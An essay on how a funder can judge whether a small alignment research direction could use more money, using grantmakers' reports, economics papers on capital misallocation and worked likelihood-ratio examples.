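# How to tell whether a thinly funded alignment research direction can use more money

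## Why some alignment research directions get little money

Alignment research is the technical work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and of catching and containing systems that do not. Foundations, governments and AI companies fund some directions more than others. Suppose a funder is deciding how to allocate another $3 million between two of the smaller directions, each of which already receives $3 million a year. In one, researchers prove theorems about how a trained system will behave in situations it did not encounter in training. In the other, researchers build monitors that check a running system for signs of sabotage.

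She can learn very little from the equal totals. The theory work may lack people who can supervise newcomers, in which case another $3 million would achieve little this year. The monitoring work may have a dozen sound proposals that nobody has funded. The reverse could also be true, or neither line may have anything more worth funding.

### What the field is and who pays for it

Alignment researchers worry that an AI system could develop goals nobody gave it and harm people in pursuing them. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) describes two jobs for researchers. One is to keep AI agents of roughly human ability under human control. The other is to find methods that would still work on systems far more capable than people. Overseers of those systems could no longer count on noticing when they were being deceived.

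A direction is a line of alignment research with its own questions, methods and people. Examples include interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network is computing internally; control, the design of safeguards meant to hold even if the AI system is working against them; and alignment theory.

Outside the AI companies, the largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $409 million over 232 grants. The next largest funder it lists, Longview Philanthropy, gave about $60 million. These sums include policy work, training and other efforts against catastrophic risks as well as alignment research, and Manifund warns that many of its numbers are best guesses. Even so, funding is so concentrated that if Coefficient's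 staff overlook a small direction, few others have the money to make up for it.

Governments also fund alignment research. In 2025 the British government launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund, and its research agency ARIA had already announced £59 million for a programme named Safeguarded AI, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. AI companies employ their own alignment researchers and give smaller sums to outsiders. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a $7.5 million grant, says that companies are well placed for research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, while independent researchers can pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas that fit no company's roadmap. If that is right, theoretical directions depend more on outside money than directions that companies want for their own products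 do.

### From application to researcher

Some grants begin when a researcher answers a published call, and others when a grantmaker (the member of a funder's staff who investigates and recommends grants) looks for someone to do a particular piece of work.

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, now closed, is an example of the application route. Applicants sent a 300-word expression of interest, and the funder aimed to answer within two weeks. It then invited strong candidates to send a research plan, a timeline and a budget. After that, a short video call would usually be enough to decide on a small grant, while a larger one needed more discussion of the funder's biggest doubts. The funder aimed to decide about two months after the application, and it did legal checks before any payment. It planned to make most grants between $50,000 and $5 million, and they could cover computing costs, salaries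 for a project of six months to two years, a new professor's laboratory or an entire research organisation.

Much of the money comes from funders that don't take general applications. Of the thirteen funders in Manifund's table, six do, and they expect to give about $142 million in 2026, less than a tenth of the table's total. The other seven rely on occasional calls or on their own searches. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation that expects to give up to $100 million this year, does not answer most of the proposals it receives. A researcher with a good plan can therefore have no obvious place to send it if no grantmaker knows them.

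Even with a grant, a research direction needs someone who can do the research. Newcomers usually learn from a mentor, an experienced researcher who helps them pick a problem, reads their results and points out when an experiment does not show what they think it shows. Fellowship programmes recruit newcomers and match them with mentors for an intensive period of research. One of these, MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), trains more than 100 people a year. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), by the funder Coefficient Giving, describes finding mentors and early research opportunities as a frequent roadblock for people entering the field. It also cites MATS's own figure that 80% of the programme's alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. That figure covers the whole field, so it does not show whether any particular small direction gains people from the programme.

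Mentors are often the people who do a direction's best research, and mentoring newcomers takes time from that research. A funder can pay for more fellowship places without increasing the time mentors have for newcomers.

### Three explanations for a small budget

If one researcher in the theory direction costs $200,000 a year, including computing and overheads, $3 million supports 15 people for a year. They could be three senior researchers with four juniors each.

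The direction is capacity-limited if it is worth funding but more research money would buy little good work now. Perhaps none of the three seniors can take on a fifth junior, nobody outside the group has the right mathematics, or the open questions do not yet break down into projects that a newcomer could finish. In each case the direction has little absorptive capacity, which is the amount of extra money it can turn into work above the funding bar within a stated period. The funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. The period matters because a direction that can use only $300,000 this year might use $3 million three years from now, if several of the juniors have become supervisors by then. The remedy is to pay for growth in capacity through training places, mentors' time, or a senior researcher's move from a neighbouring field.

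A misallocated direction, by contrast, gets less money than its marginal return warrants. It already has people with sound plans and someone to supervise them, so they could put the next $3 million to good use almost immediately.

A good direction can be thinly funded for several reasons. Grantmakers favour subjects they understand, and Open Philanthropy described its list of 21 research areas as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". Donors also have preferences. Coefficient Giving reported in 2025 that it could typically point outside donors to AI safety grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal grants of Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. It said this was partly because Good Ventures chose not to fund some good opportunities. Coefficient Giving was recruiting donors when it made this claim, and part of the advantage came from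 policy groups, for whom the source of the money matters in itself. I would not apply the multiple to a research direction, but it is some evidence that the best opportunities do not always get money first.

Funders can also hold back money because their judgement of a field is out of date. Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research projects in 2024, and Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, concluded that this had been too slow. He blamed difficulty hiring senior staff and disappointment with the returns on earlier technical grants, and thought the organisation had not noticed quickly enough how AI progress was changing those returns. Berger runs the organisation and was judging in hindsight, and he added that the results of spending more remained to be seen.

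The trouble with senior hires is an example of a funder-side bottleneck, a shortage of staff or procedures at the funder that keeps usable money from reaching good projects. This is one cause of misallocation and can be severe. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving estimated that a new colleague would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually go unspent for another year.

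A commenter found this hard to square with what he could see. He named five organisations that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use, and pointed out that another fund managed to distribute millions with temporary grantmakers who worked for a month or two. The reply from Coefficient Giving offered four reasons why an organisation doing good work might still be short of money:

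- It wants to draw on a wider range of funders, and money from the others is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but less per dollar than the funder's bar requires.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and the funder cannot re-examine every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting for an investigation that no member of staff has time to do.

Only the last two reasons are shortages of staff time at the funder. The second is a judgement about the value of the extra work, so having more grantmakers would change it only if they judged the work differently. In all four cases, an outsider sees a good organisation with an unfilled budget.

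When the funder is the bottleneck, it has to hire grantmakers, delegate decisions to people who know the direction, or remove steps from its procedure. A larger budget would leave more money unspent, and a training programme for researchers would add applicants to the queue. Coefficient Giving has tried removing steps. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator.

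The remaining explanation is that the direction is low-merit, meaning that extra work on it would fall below the funding bar even if supervisors and trained people were plentiful. The current work may still be worthwhile, but the present $3 million may already cover the two or three questions worth asking, leaving only minor variations. Or the whole approach may have too small a chance of working. In either case, the remedy is to spend the money elsewhere.

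It can be hard to tell from a funder's behaviour that it holds this view. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for proposals in three of its 21 areas: more transparent model architectures, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and new approaches to aligning superintelligence. It did not call any of them unimportant, and it described as important the possibility behind the third, that no current approach will be enough for superintelligent systems. A high bar might mean that the funder expects little from most proposals in an area, or that its staff find good proposals hard to recognise. A small number of grants would not show the reason.

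Often, more than one of the three labels will fit a real direction. The monitoring group might use $800,000 well immediately, need two years of training before it could use the next million, and have no worthwhile plans beyond that. Each label therefore applies to a particular sum over a particular period.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose the funder gives the second $3 million to the theory direction while it is capacity-limited, and the money pays for 15 more juniors. Three seniors now supervise 27 people. If each senior has 20 hours a week for supervision, each junior's share falls from five hours to a little over two. The new juniors do weaker work than they would with proper help, and the original twelve get worse supervision than before. If the seniors spend more hours supervising, their own research suffers. The loss can therefore be larger than the $3 million, because the grant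 also damages work that was going well.

The weak results can also mislead later funders, who may conclude that the ideas were poor when the direction had only grown too quickly. Berger's account shows that disappointment with past grants can hold back new ones, though he does not say that premature growth caused that disappointment.

If the monitoring direction could have used the money but the funder waits two years, the direction loses 30 person-years of research, assuming the same cost. Some of those 15 people would have become supervisors, and a few will have taken other jobs. Paying double in the third year does not undo this. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire, plan and expand, so money today is worth more to them than the same money in two years. The delay is especially harmful to basic research, which Open Philanthropy notes can take many years or even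 decades to produce usable techniques.

I don't think either mistake is always worse. If powerful AI systems arrive within a few years, a two-year delay may use up most of the time available, but wasting supervisors' time is also a serious loss to a direction that has only three of them. A funder can limit both risks by making part of a grant conditional. Coefficient Giving's 2026 grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, has a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. If Resolution cannot hire the people it needs, Coefficient Giving need not pay all of the further $52 million.

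### Why total spending cannot separate the explanations

One would expect a small total under all three explanations. Berger similarly says that virtually no funding in an area can be a sign of great promise but also of great uncertainty. The total measures past spending, but a funder deciding whether to give more needs to know what the next dollar would buy. A direction can have an excellent record on its first $3 million and no use for a fourth million, or a mediocre record and one outstanding proposal awaiting funding.

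The total is also less solid than it looks, since it depends on what the person counting includes. For Open Philanthropy's spending in 2024 alone, there are three published figures:

| Source | Amount | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | about $12 million | technical alignment and oversight projects |
| Berger | roughly $50 million | technical AI safety research projects |
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million | technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) |

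A sum of $3 million is a quarter of the smallest figure and less than 2% of the largest. The boundaries of a direction are just as flexible. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists dozens of research agendas and splits interpretability into many separate entries. Many entries look short of money when each is treated as its own direction, but together they form one large field.

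Grant totals also leave out researchers at AI companies. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff work on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour by optimising its outputs, and that most of the industry funds it. The estimate is rough, because Arb's reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of them. Even so, a direction like this could receive almost nothing from foundations and still be crowded.

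Finally, $3 million buys more research in some directions than in others. It might support 15 theorists who need little more than salaries, or five experimenters with large computing bills, so two directions with equal budgets can differ threefold in the number of people who might supervise a newcomer. To choose between the explanations for a small budget, the funder needs observations that are more probable under one than under the others. She has to look for them among the proposals that narrowly missed a grant and the people who are waiting for a mentor or a job.

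## What would distinguish a capacity limit from misallocation

The funder with $3 million to place needs to estimate, for each direction, the value of the next dollar spent there this year. That value can be far below the average value per dollar at the present budget. If $3 million a year spent on the theory direction produces work worth 9 million units, the average is 3 units per dollar. Another million might still add only 0.4 units per dollar, because the three senior researchers have no time to take on more juniors.

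Effective Altruism Concepts, an online reference work, warns that past averages overstate what more money will do if returns diminish. Charity evaluators therefore ask about an organisation's room for more funding, the extra sum it could spend well in a stated period. What counts as spending "well" is a matter of definition. Effective Altruism Concepts also cites an argument by Max Dalton and Owen Cotton-Barratt that returns generally fall off smoothly, so a curve is clearer than a "funding gap" with a definite edge. In a direction with three supervisors, the curve may have steps. An extra $100,000 might be too little to hire anyone, while $300,000 would pay for a fourth supervisor who makes several juniors productive. The funder should estimate the value of sums that would each buy something specific.

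GiveWell, a charity evaluator, distinguishes what an additional donation causes from how the charity officially uses it. If a theory group would have run a summer workshop anyway, a grant earmarked for the workshop funds whatever the group does with the money it saves.

Grantees' own estimates need similar care. GiveWell's *Top Charities' Room for More Funding* (2019) defined a charity's gap as the amount the charity believed it could use effectively, minus the money GiveWell expected its regular donors to give. A research group can sincerely believe it would use $2 million effectively even if the funder has a better use for the money.

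### Three directions and one bar

Let the funder choose her unit so that her funding bar is 1.0 unit of value per dollar. She looks at three directions:

- In direction A, the next $1 million yields 0.4 per dollar now, but would yield 1.5 in three years.
- In direction B, it yields 1.6 now.
- In direction C, it yields 0.4 now and at every later date.

Direction A is capacity-limited, B is misallocated, and C is low-merit. A million dollars of research grants to B produces 1.6 million units, 0.6 million more than the same money would produce at the bar. In A or C, it produces 0.6 million fewer than at the bar.

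Even careful measurement of this year's returns cannot tell the funder whether a direction is like A or like C. This doesn't affect this year's research grants, since she should refuse both, but it matters when she considers paying for capacity. Suppose A will reach 1.5 units per dollar only if someone spends $300,000 now on training new supervisors. A million dollars spent in three years' time will then produce 1.5 million units in A, instead of 1 million at the bar. The training gains half a million units for $300,000, or about 1.7 per dollar, so it clears the bar. The same training in C gains nothing, because the funder would still send the later million somewhere else.

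This calculation counts only one year of later grants and assumes that the training works. If the training has an even chance of working, the expected gain falls to about 0.8 per dollar, which is below the bar unless the new supervisors are also useful for a second year. Even a funder who is right that a direction is limited by capacity still has to check whether adding capacity is worth the cost.

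The figures also depend on the size of the grant and on the funder. B's second million might yield 1.1 and its third 0.7, in which case B should get only two million. A funder with a bar of 0.3 would fund all three directions today.

### Which kind of spending, and by when

Whether a research direction can absorb more money depends on the kind of spending and the period. Direction A cannot use more research grants this year, but it might make excellent use of an administrator who frees ten hours a week of a senior researcher's time, enough to supervise two more juniors at five hours each. The administrator could start within months, whereas a new doctoral student might take years to become a supervisor.

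Evaluators who assess whether an organization can use more money first set a time period. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors, asked charities in 2022 to project their revenue, spending and plans over the next 30 months. Its staff then rated how confident they were in each projection and in the charity's ability to carry out its plans.

Answers can go out of date quickly. GiveWell expected to carry about $110 million over from 2021 into 2022, because it had received more than it chose to spend on highly cost-effective opportunities. It later found that it had calculated the sum imprecisely, and it carried over much less. By mid-2022, GiveWell (2022) no longer expected to have enough for all the cost-effective opportunities it found. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a forum post by a grant recipient, describes a similar reversal in alignment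 funding within a month or two. Its evidence was mostly word of mouth, including a report that one grant round, Lightspeed Grants, had received far more promising applications than it could fund. The post leaves open whether the shortage would last.

A direction can be capacity-limited today because past misallocation left it with too little money. If nobody funded junior researchers in the theory direction five years ago, few people can supervise there now. Groups that expect no funding also have little reason to plan an expansion or keep a list of people they would hire. A large research grant this year would not repair the earlier mistake, but a credible promise of money in three years might, because people could start preparing to use it.

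### Unequal returns among factories

Economists face a related problem when one factory earns much more from an extra machine than another. They have to determine whether something has kept capital from reaching the factory with the higher return or whether expansion just takes time.

*Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (Hsieh and Klenow, 2008) begins with two firms that have identical technology. One borrows cheaply from a state bank because of its political connections, and the other pays high interest to informal lenders. The second firm stops investing while an extra unit of capital would still earn a high return, so moving capital to it from the first would raise total output. In the paper's model, every plant in an industry would earn the same revenue from a standard bundle of capital and labour if there were no distortions, so a plant that earns more than that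 is too small.

They applied the model to manufacturing data on about 40,000 Indian plants a year from 1987 to 1994, between 100,000 and just over 200,000 Chinese firms a year from 1998 to 2005, and more than 160,000 American plants in each of five censuses. They compared plants only within narrowly defined industries. In the latest year for each country, the plant at the 90th percentile earned 5.0 times as much per bundle as the plant at the 10th in India, 4.9 times as much in China and 3.3 times as much in the United States.

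Hsieh and Klenow treated only part of the gap in returns between plants as waste. Equalising returns would have raised American manufacturing productivity by 30–43%, but they suspected that some of this reflected measurement error and adjustment costs. They therefore used the United States as a benchmark and estimated that narrowing the gaps to the American size would raise manufacturing productivity by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India. These estimates depend heavily on how readily buyers are assumed to switch between different plants' products. Using a higher value from the published range raises the estimated gain from fully equalising returns in China in 2005 from 87% to 184%.

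Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2014), in *Dynamic Inputs and Resource (Mis)Allocation*, showed that gaps in returns like these can arise without any distortion. In their model, a firm chooses its capital before it knows how productive it will be, and changing the amount of capital is costly. A firm that turns out more productive than expected has too little capital for a while, and one that turns out less productive has too much. Their returns differ at any given time even though each firm is investing as well as it can, so an allocation that looks inefficient in a snapshot "may well be efficient in a dynamic sense".

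They tested the model on nine data sets covering 40 countries. As the model predicts, industries in which productivity varied more from year to year also had wider gaps in the return to capital. They report that the model explains 80–90% of the variation in those gaps across industries and countries.

That percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because the measure of fit compares the model's errors with the raw size of the gaps, so any model that gets the general level right scores well. In the eight countries with detailed data, returns range from 0.98 to 1.56 on a logarithmic scale, and a flat guess of 1.3 for every country would score about 0.98 out of 1. The model still shows that ordinary adjustment costs can generate gaps of the observed size. A funder therefore can't conclude from unequal returns between two directions alone that anyone has made a mistake.

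### Separating the causes

David and Venkateswaran (2019), in *The Sources of Capital Misallocation*, tried to measure how much each cause contributes, but every statistic they could compute reflected several causes at once. For example, adjustment costs and policies that hold back the most productive firms both make a firm's investment less variable, so low variability cannot show which of the two is responsible.

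The two causes have opposite effects on a second statistic, the correlation between a firm's investment in one year and the next. A firm with high adjustment costs spreads its investment over several years, so it invests similar amounts in successive years. A firm that a policy holds back responds less to its own lasting productivity, so temporary influences account for more of its investment and the correlation is lower. An economist can use both statistics together to separate the two causes. David and Venkateswaran added further statistics to separate the other causes, and used 797,047 yearly records of Chinese firms and 34,260 of American ones from 1998 to 2009.

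| Share of the spread in returns to capital | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjustment costs | 1.3% | 10.8% |
| Uncertainty about productivity | 10.3% | 7.3% |
| Other factors that vary with productivity | 47.4% | 14.4% |
| Other factors that come and go | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Other factors that are permanent | 44.4% | 64.7% |

(The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because David and Venkateswaran calculated each cause as if it acted alone.)

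David and Venkateswaran estimate small adjustment costs in their full model. When they fitted a model with adjustment costs as the only cause to the variability of Chinese investment, the estimate was about ten times as high, which bears on the disagreement with Asker and colleagues. Anyone who considers only one explanation will tend to overestimate its importance. A funder who already believes that the theory direction lacks supervisors can likewise fit nearly every fact about it to that belief.

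The "other factors" include distortions, but also differences between firms in technology and in the prices they can charge. David and Venkateswaran estimate that these differences could account for at most 27% of the spread in China and as much as 58% in the United States. Ruling out adjustment costs therefore would not show that the remaining spread was misallocation.

A funder cannot run these calculations on alignment research because they require revenue figures, and a theorem about generalisation, unlike a factory's output, has no price. The economists also infer the return to an extra unit of capital from average revenue per unit, which is valid only under their assumption about how production works. In a direction with three overstretched supervisors, the next dollar's return can differ greatly from the average. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that scientific attention to interpretability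 is about 37 times what would be expected from its roughly $1 million in recorded grants. This ratio of averages would be high if interpretability received too little grant money, but also if AI companies paid for most of the work.

Productivity in these models also changes for reasons outside the firm's control, whereas a research grant can raise a direction's later productivity by training juniors to become supervisors. A research direction also can't buy experienced supervisors the way a growing factory buys machines. The 1.3% and 10.8% in the table therefore don't carry over to research, where adjustment costs may matter far more. A funder can still use the method, which is to look for facts that would differ depending on which explanation is correct.

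### When a fact counts as evidence

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a fact favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the fact if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true:

likelihood ratio = P(fact | misallocated) ÷ P(fact | capacity-limited)

To update her view, the funder multiplies the odds she gave the two explanations beforehand by this ratio. (With several facts she can multiply in several ratios, provided she allows for facts that overlap.)

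A request for more money from a direction's senior researchers can be sincere and still not help a funder tell misallocation from a capacity limit. Suppose that of 100 thinly funded directions, 50 are misallocated and 50 are capacity-limited. The senior researchers ask for money in 45 of each group, in the first because they have good projects waiting and in the second because they are overworked and would like more staff. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, so after hearing the request, the funder should still consider the two explanations equally likely.

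She can learn more from the same conversation by asking the seniors to name a researcher who could start within three months and a supervisor with five free hours a week, and then checking with both people. Perhaps the seniors could do that in 30 of the 50 misallocated directions but only 5 of the 50 capacity-limited ones. The ratio is now 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6, so if they can name both people, even odds become six to one in favour of misallocation. These probabilities are invented, and she would have to estimate real ones from experience with other directions. Writing her estimates down before she asks still helps, because once she has the answer, it will be easy to believe that her favourite explanation predicted it.

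Each ratio compares only two explanations. The seniors in a low-merit direction would ask for money too, and they could well name an eager recruit and a supervisor with time to spare. The funder has to judge the project itself to rule out low merit. More generally, facts about what the next dollar would buy today can distinguish B from A and C. To distinguish A from C, she needs facts about what would happen if capacity grew, such as whether well-supervised newcomers go on to do work above the bar.

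### Choices to make before collecting anything

The first is where to draw the direction's boundaries. Asker and colleagues faced this problem with their American data, which divided manufacturing into 188 industries, compared with between 8 and 52 in their other countries. When they assumed that every industry used the same technology, their model scored 0.879 outside the United States but only 0.223 within it. The American score rose to 0.806 when they let each industry have its own technology. An assumption that is harmless for broad groups can fail badly for narrow ones. In alignment research, if we use a broad label such as interpretability, we may overlook a small theoretical branch with no supervisors inside a large experimental field with plenty.

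It is often unclear whether there is enough supervision, so a sensible boundary includes the projects that the same people could supervise. Interpretability and theoretical work belong inside the same boundary if an experienced interpretability researcher could guide a newcomer on a theoretical project after a month's reading, but not if she would need two years. The funder should draw the boundary before seeing the figures, then check whether a somewhat wider one would change the answer.

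The funder also needs comparison directions. If a quarter of fundable applicants in the theory direction are turned away, the rate might be the same in a well-funded direction with similar work, and then it would not be evidence of misallocation between the two. Hsieh and Klenow used the United States as their benchmark in this way, so their result leaves out any misallocation there. This problem is worse in alignment research, where one funder is so large. If Coefficient Giving is short of grantmakers, good proposals may be waiting in every direction, and a comparison between directions will not reveal it. The funder should therefore look at the absolute number of good projects without money as well as the difference between directions.

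The funder also has to choose a period to measure. A year suits research grants, since it usually includes at least one full round of applications, and three years or more suits a question about supervisors. But a single year can mislead. Hsieh and Klenow, for example, estimated that in 1991 India could have gained around 40% by moving to American efficiency, and that in 1994 it could have gained 59%. Older records give the funder more cases, but they may describe a direction that has since doubled in size or lost its best supervisor.

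Anyone trying to distinguish a capacity limit from misallocation will want more cases, because the numbers are tiny. Asker and colleagues dropped any country with fewer than 25 observations from their wider survey. The UK AI Security Institute has announced the first 60 grants of its Alignment Project. Spread evenly over a dozen directions, these would be five each, well below that cutoff.

Suppose the funder has five refused proposals from one direction. She expects 60% of such proposals to be fundable if the direction is misallocated and 20% if it is capacity-limited. If she judges two of the five fundable, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1, which is almost no evidence either way. With three, the ratio would be nearly 7 in favour of misallocation, and with one, more than 5 in favour of a capacity limit. The result can therefore change if one reviewer changes their mind about one proposal.

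She should therefore record "two of five", not "40%", and pool results from several years or neighbouring directions only if she has reason to think they are alike. Unlike the economists, who could not visit hundreds of thousands of firms, she can read all five proposals, have a second reviewer judge them without seeing the first reviewer's verdict, and call the applicants to ask what they would have done with the money.

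## Judging the applications near the funding bar

Once the funder has more than a few refused proposals to read, she can rank the whole set roughly and read closely only those near her bar. The best applications in a direction usually have money already and the worst should not get any, so the next $3 million would pay for those in between.

### Ranking a direction's applications

She begins with a year's applications in the direction, including those sent to other funders if the applicants agree to share them. For each one she estimates:

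expected value per dollar = (probability of success × value if it succeeds) ÷ full cost

A project's full cost includes other people's time. A $200,000 project with a 20% chance of a result worth 1.5 million units has an expected value of 1.5 units per dollar. If it also takes supervision that the grantmaker values at $50,000, the expected value falls to 1.2 units per dollar.

She then sorts the applications by value from highest to lowest, adds up their costs on the way down, and marks the point where the value falls below her bar of 1.0. The applications above the mark that nobody has paid for are fundable but unfunded, and their total cost is the most useful number on the list. She also needs to know how steeply quality falls near the mark, which she can find out by adding up the costs again with the bar at 0.8 and at 1.2.

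A funder should set its bar before looking at the budget. If it funds applications in ranked order until the money runs out and then calls the last one the bar, it will never find that it refused a fundable application. Some public research funders judge quality separately from the budget. European Research Council panels give an A to proposals that fully meet the council's standard of excellence and recommend them for funding if there is enough money, so a proposal can get an A but no grant. The European Union awards a Seal of Excellence to Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship applications that score at least 85% but fall outside the budget. Counting such proposals gives the rate of excellent work that goes unfunded. An alignment funder should also judge applications before looking at the budget, but against its own bar, because these labels don't take cost into account.

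Applications can also compete for the same person. If four theory proposals name the same supervisor, who has time for only one, the funder should count only the best as fundable. If the funder scored them separately, all four might clear the bar, and it would count $800,000 of unfunded work when the direction could use only $200,000.

### Two lists with the same acceptance rate

Suppose ten researchers apply in each of the funder's two directions, each asking for $200,000, and other funders pay for the best three in each. Her estimates of value per dollar are:

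| | Monitoring | Theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Funded | 2.4, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.4, 2.0, 1.3 |
| Refused, above the bar | 1.7, 1.5, 1.4, 1.1 | none |
| Refused, below the bar | 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 |

Monitoring and theory research both have an acceptance rate of 30%, but four of the seven fundable applications in monitoring are unfunded. Funding them would cost $800,000 and produce 1.14 million units, 340,000 more than the same money produces at the funding bar. The next four applications in theory research would also cost $800,000 but would produce 320,000 units, 480,000 fewer than at the bar.

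The theory result also depends less on where she puts the bar. Her unfunded sum for monitoring is $1 million with a bar of 0.8 and $600,000 with a bar of 1.2, but the sum for the theory direction is zero with either. She should make the same list for a larger direction and compare each direction's unfunded sum with its current spending, because an extra $800,000 is 27% of a $3 million budget but less than 3% of a $30 million one.

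An empty middle row rules out misallocation among the people who applied, but theory could still be capacity-limited or low-merit. To find out which, the funder can ask reviewers to score the proposals again as if each applicant had a good supervisor and enough training. If the proposal that scored 0.5 rises to 1.5, the idea is sound and the direction lacks people. If it stays at 0.5, better supervision would not help. The second score is a guess, so reviewers should write down what they assumed.

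A more basic problem with acceptance rates is that they depend on what the funder counts as an application. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported on sixteen months of grants at the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, in its later years mostly for work on risks from AI. The fund accepted 50.0% of applications excluding those it rejected without a full review, and 37.4% including them.

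### The Long-Term Future Fund's marginal grants

In August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund also published something close to a ranked list, *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* One of the fund's managers sorted six months of applications by average score, on a scale from −5 to +5, and added up their costs, starting from the highest-scoring. He and a colleague then picked applications at random from each level of spending, and the colleague blended them into fictional examples. The examples below come from alignment research, though the fund's list also covered policy and biosecurity.

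| Budget for six months | Score needed | A project the fund could add at this budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | A year for a machine learning PhD to develop a new approach to interpretability ($120,000) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety evaluations ($75,000) |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year for a computer science PhD, whose earlier grant for training produced little, to move into agent foundations, the theory of goal-directed systems ($85,000) |
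| $10 million | below 2.0 | Six months for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research at a well-known institution ($40,000) |

The descriptions show the drop in quality. The graduate at the $5 million level has a senior collaborator, while the applicant at $7.5 million has already had one disappointing grant. At $10 million, the list includes $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers did not consider particularly impactful.

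The scores are less informative than the descriptions. Fund managers mostly used the scores to show how likely an application was to deserve funding, and they scored applications far from the threshold less carefully. An application scored 2.0 is therefore not necessarily 80% as valuable as one scored 2.5. The fund also assumed that a larger budget would not attract better applications, so the list covers the projects available at one moment.

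The fund was short of money when it wrote this. It had raised its bar at the end of 2022, and Bergal and colleagues calculated that the new bar would have excluded 28% of its grants from earlier that year. By July 2023 it was spending about $1 million a month and had $993,000 in reserve. It put on hold about the bottom 40% of the grants above its bar, and expected to make several of them after raising more money.

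Those held applications met the fund's own standard but had not been funded. By August, the fund had raised its threshold from 2.5 to 2.9, so an application scoring 2.7 had gone from fundable to below the bar, although the project had not changed. Comparing unfunded sums between years therefore requires applying the same bar to both.

A rough estimate of such a sum exists for the Lightspeed Grants round of the same year, which drew about 600 requests with a combined default size of around $150 million. One evaluator identified $15–20 million of grants that met the bar he had used in earlier rounds elsewhere, and thought he could have found another $5–10 million with more time. He expected the round to distribute $5–10 million. On his figures, the round would leave at least $5 million of fundable work without money. It would also, rightly, not fund most of the $150 million requested, so the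 total requested is a very poor measure of absorptive capacity.

In November 2023 the fund's managers described ten applications, again in fictional form, that they had narrowly turned down for lack of money. Two involved singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how neural networks learn. One applicant wanted $100,000 to finish a PhD, and the other wanted $130,000 for a year of independent research. A third applicant wanted $50,000 for nine months of work on lie detectors for language models, after a smaller grant that had gone fairly well. The two singular learning theory requests total $230,000 for one small subject, so a funder interested in theory has reason to ask for the real applications. That total doesn't measure the subject's funding gap, because the managers chose promising cases and based each one on up to three applications.

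In late 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more cases from close to its bar. They included:

- $60,000 for six months of research on detecting deception in language models
- $65,000 for a benchmark of goal-directed behaviour
- $6,000 for weekend work on replacing parts of a neural network with readable programs

The fund had given money to only some of the nine but did not mark which, and readers cannot tell from the descriptions. That suggests quality near the bar was falling gradually, as in the monitoring list, but it also means that nobody outside the fund can work out how much went unfunded.

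In 2026, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* announced that the Long-Term Future Fund was closing. Its managers were stepping back, partly because they had other valuable work and partly because the unusual grants they liked best created legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund. They planned to distribute about $2.8 million among existing applicants and other projects, much of it through Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several funders assess the same applications. They planned to give another $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

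The managers expected to spend the balance without lowering their bar by much, so they evidently believed that a few million dollars of work near the old standard still needed funding. EA Funds, which runs the successor, believes the field has enough opportunities to use several times the successor's seed money of about $1 million, but it was raising funds when it wrote this and listed no projects. Neither estimate is specific to one research direction, and a funder deciding in 2026 needs a new set of applications.

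### Different bars for different topics

Some funders set different bars for different topics before any applications arrive. In its 2025 call for technical research, Open Philanthropy starred eight areas as favourites, set a high bar for three and left ten unmarked. The starred areas included control evaluations and methods for estimating how often a model will misbehave in very rare ways. Open Philanthropy recommended the latter to researchers with a strong theoretical background. Theoretical work on why trained models generalise well or badly was unmarked.

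In its guide to the areas, Open Philanthropy (2025) said it set the high bar because it thought transparent architectures and conceptual work had attracted more intellectual interest than their tractability justified, and new approaches to aligning superintelligence had not made clear progress. Another reason, which applied to all three areas, was that "we may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals".

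A new reviewer could make up for the lack of expertise, but not for poor tractability. A funder who inherits rejected proposals in these areas should therefore have a specialist reread them before judging them weak.

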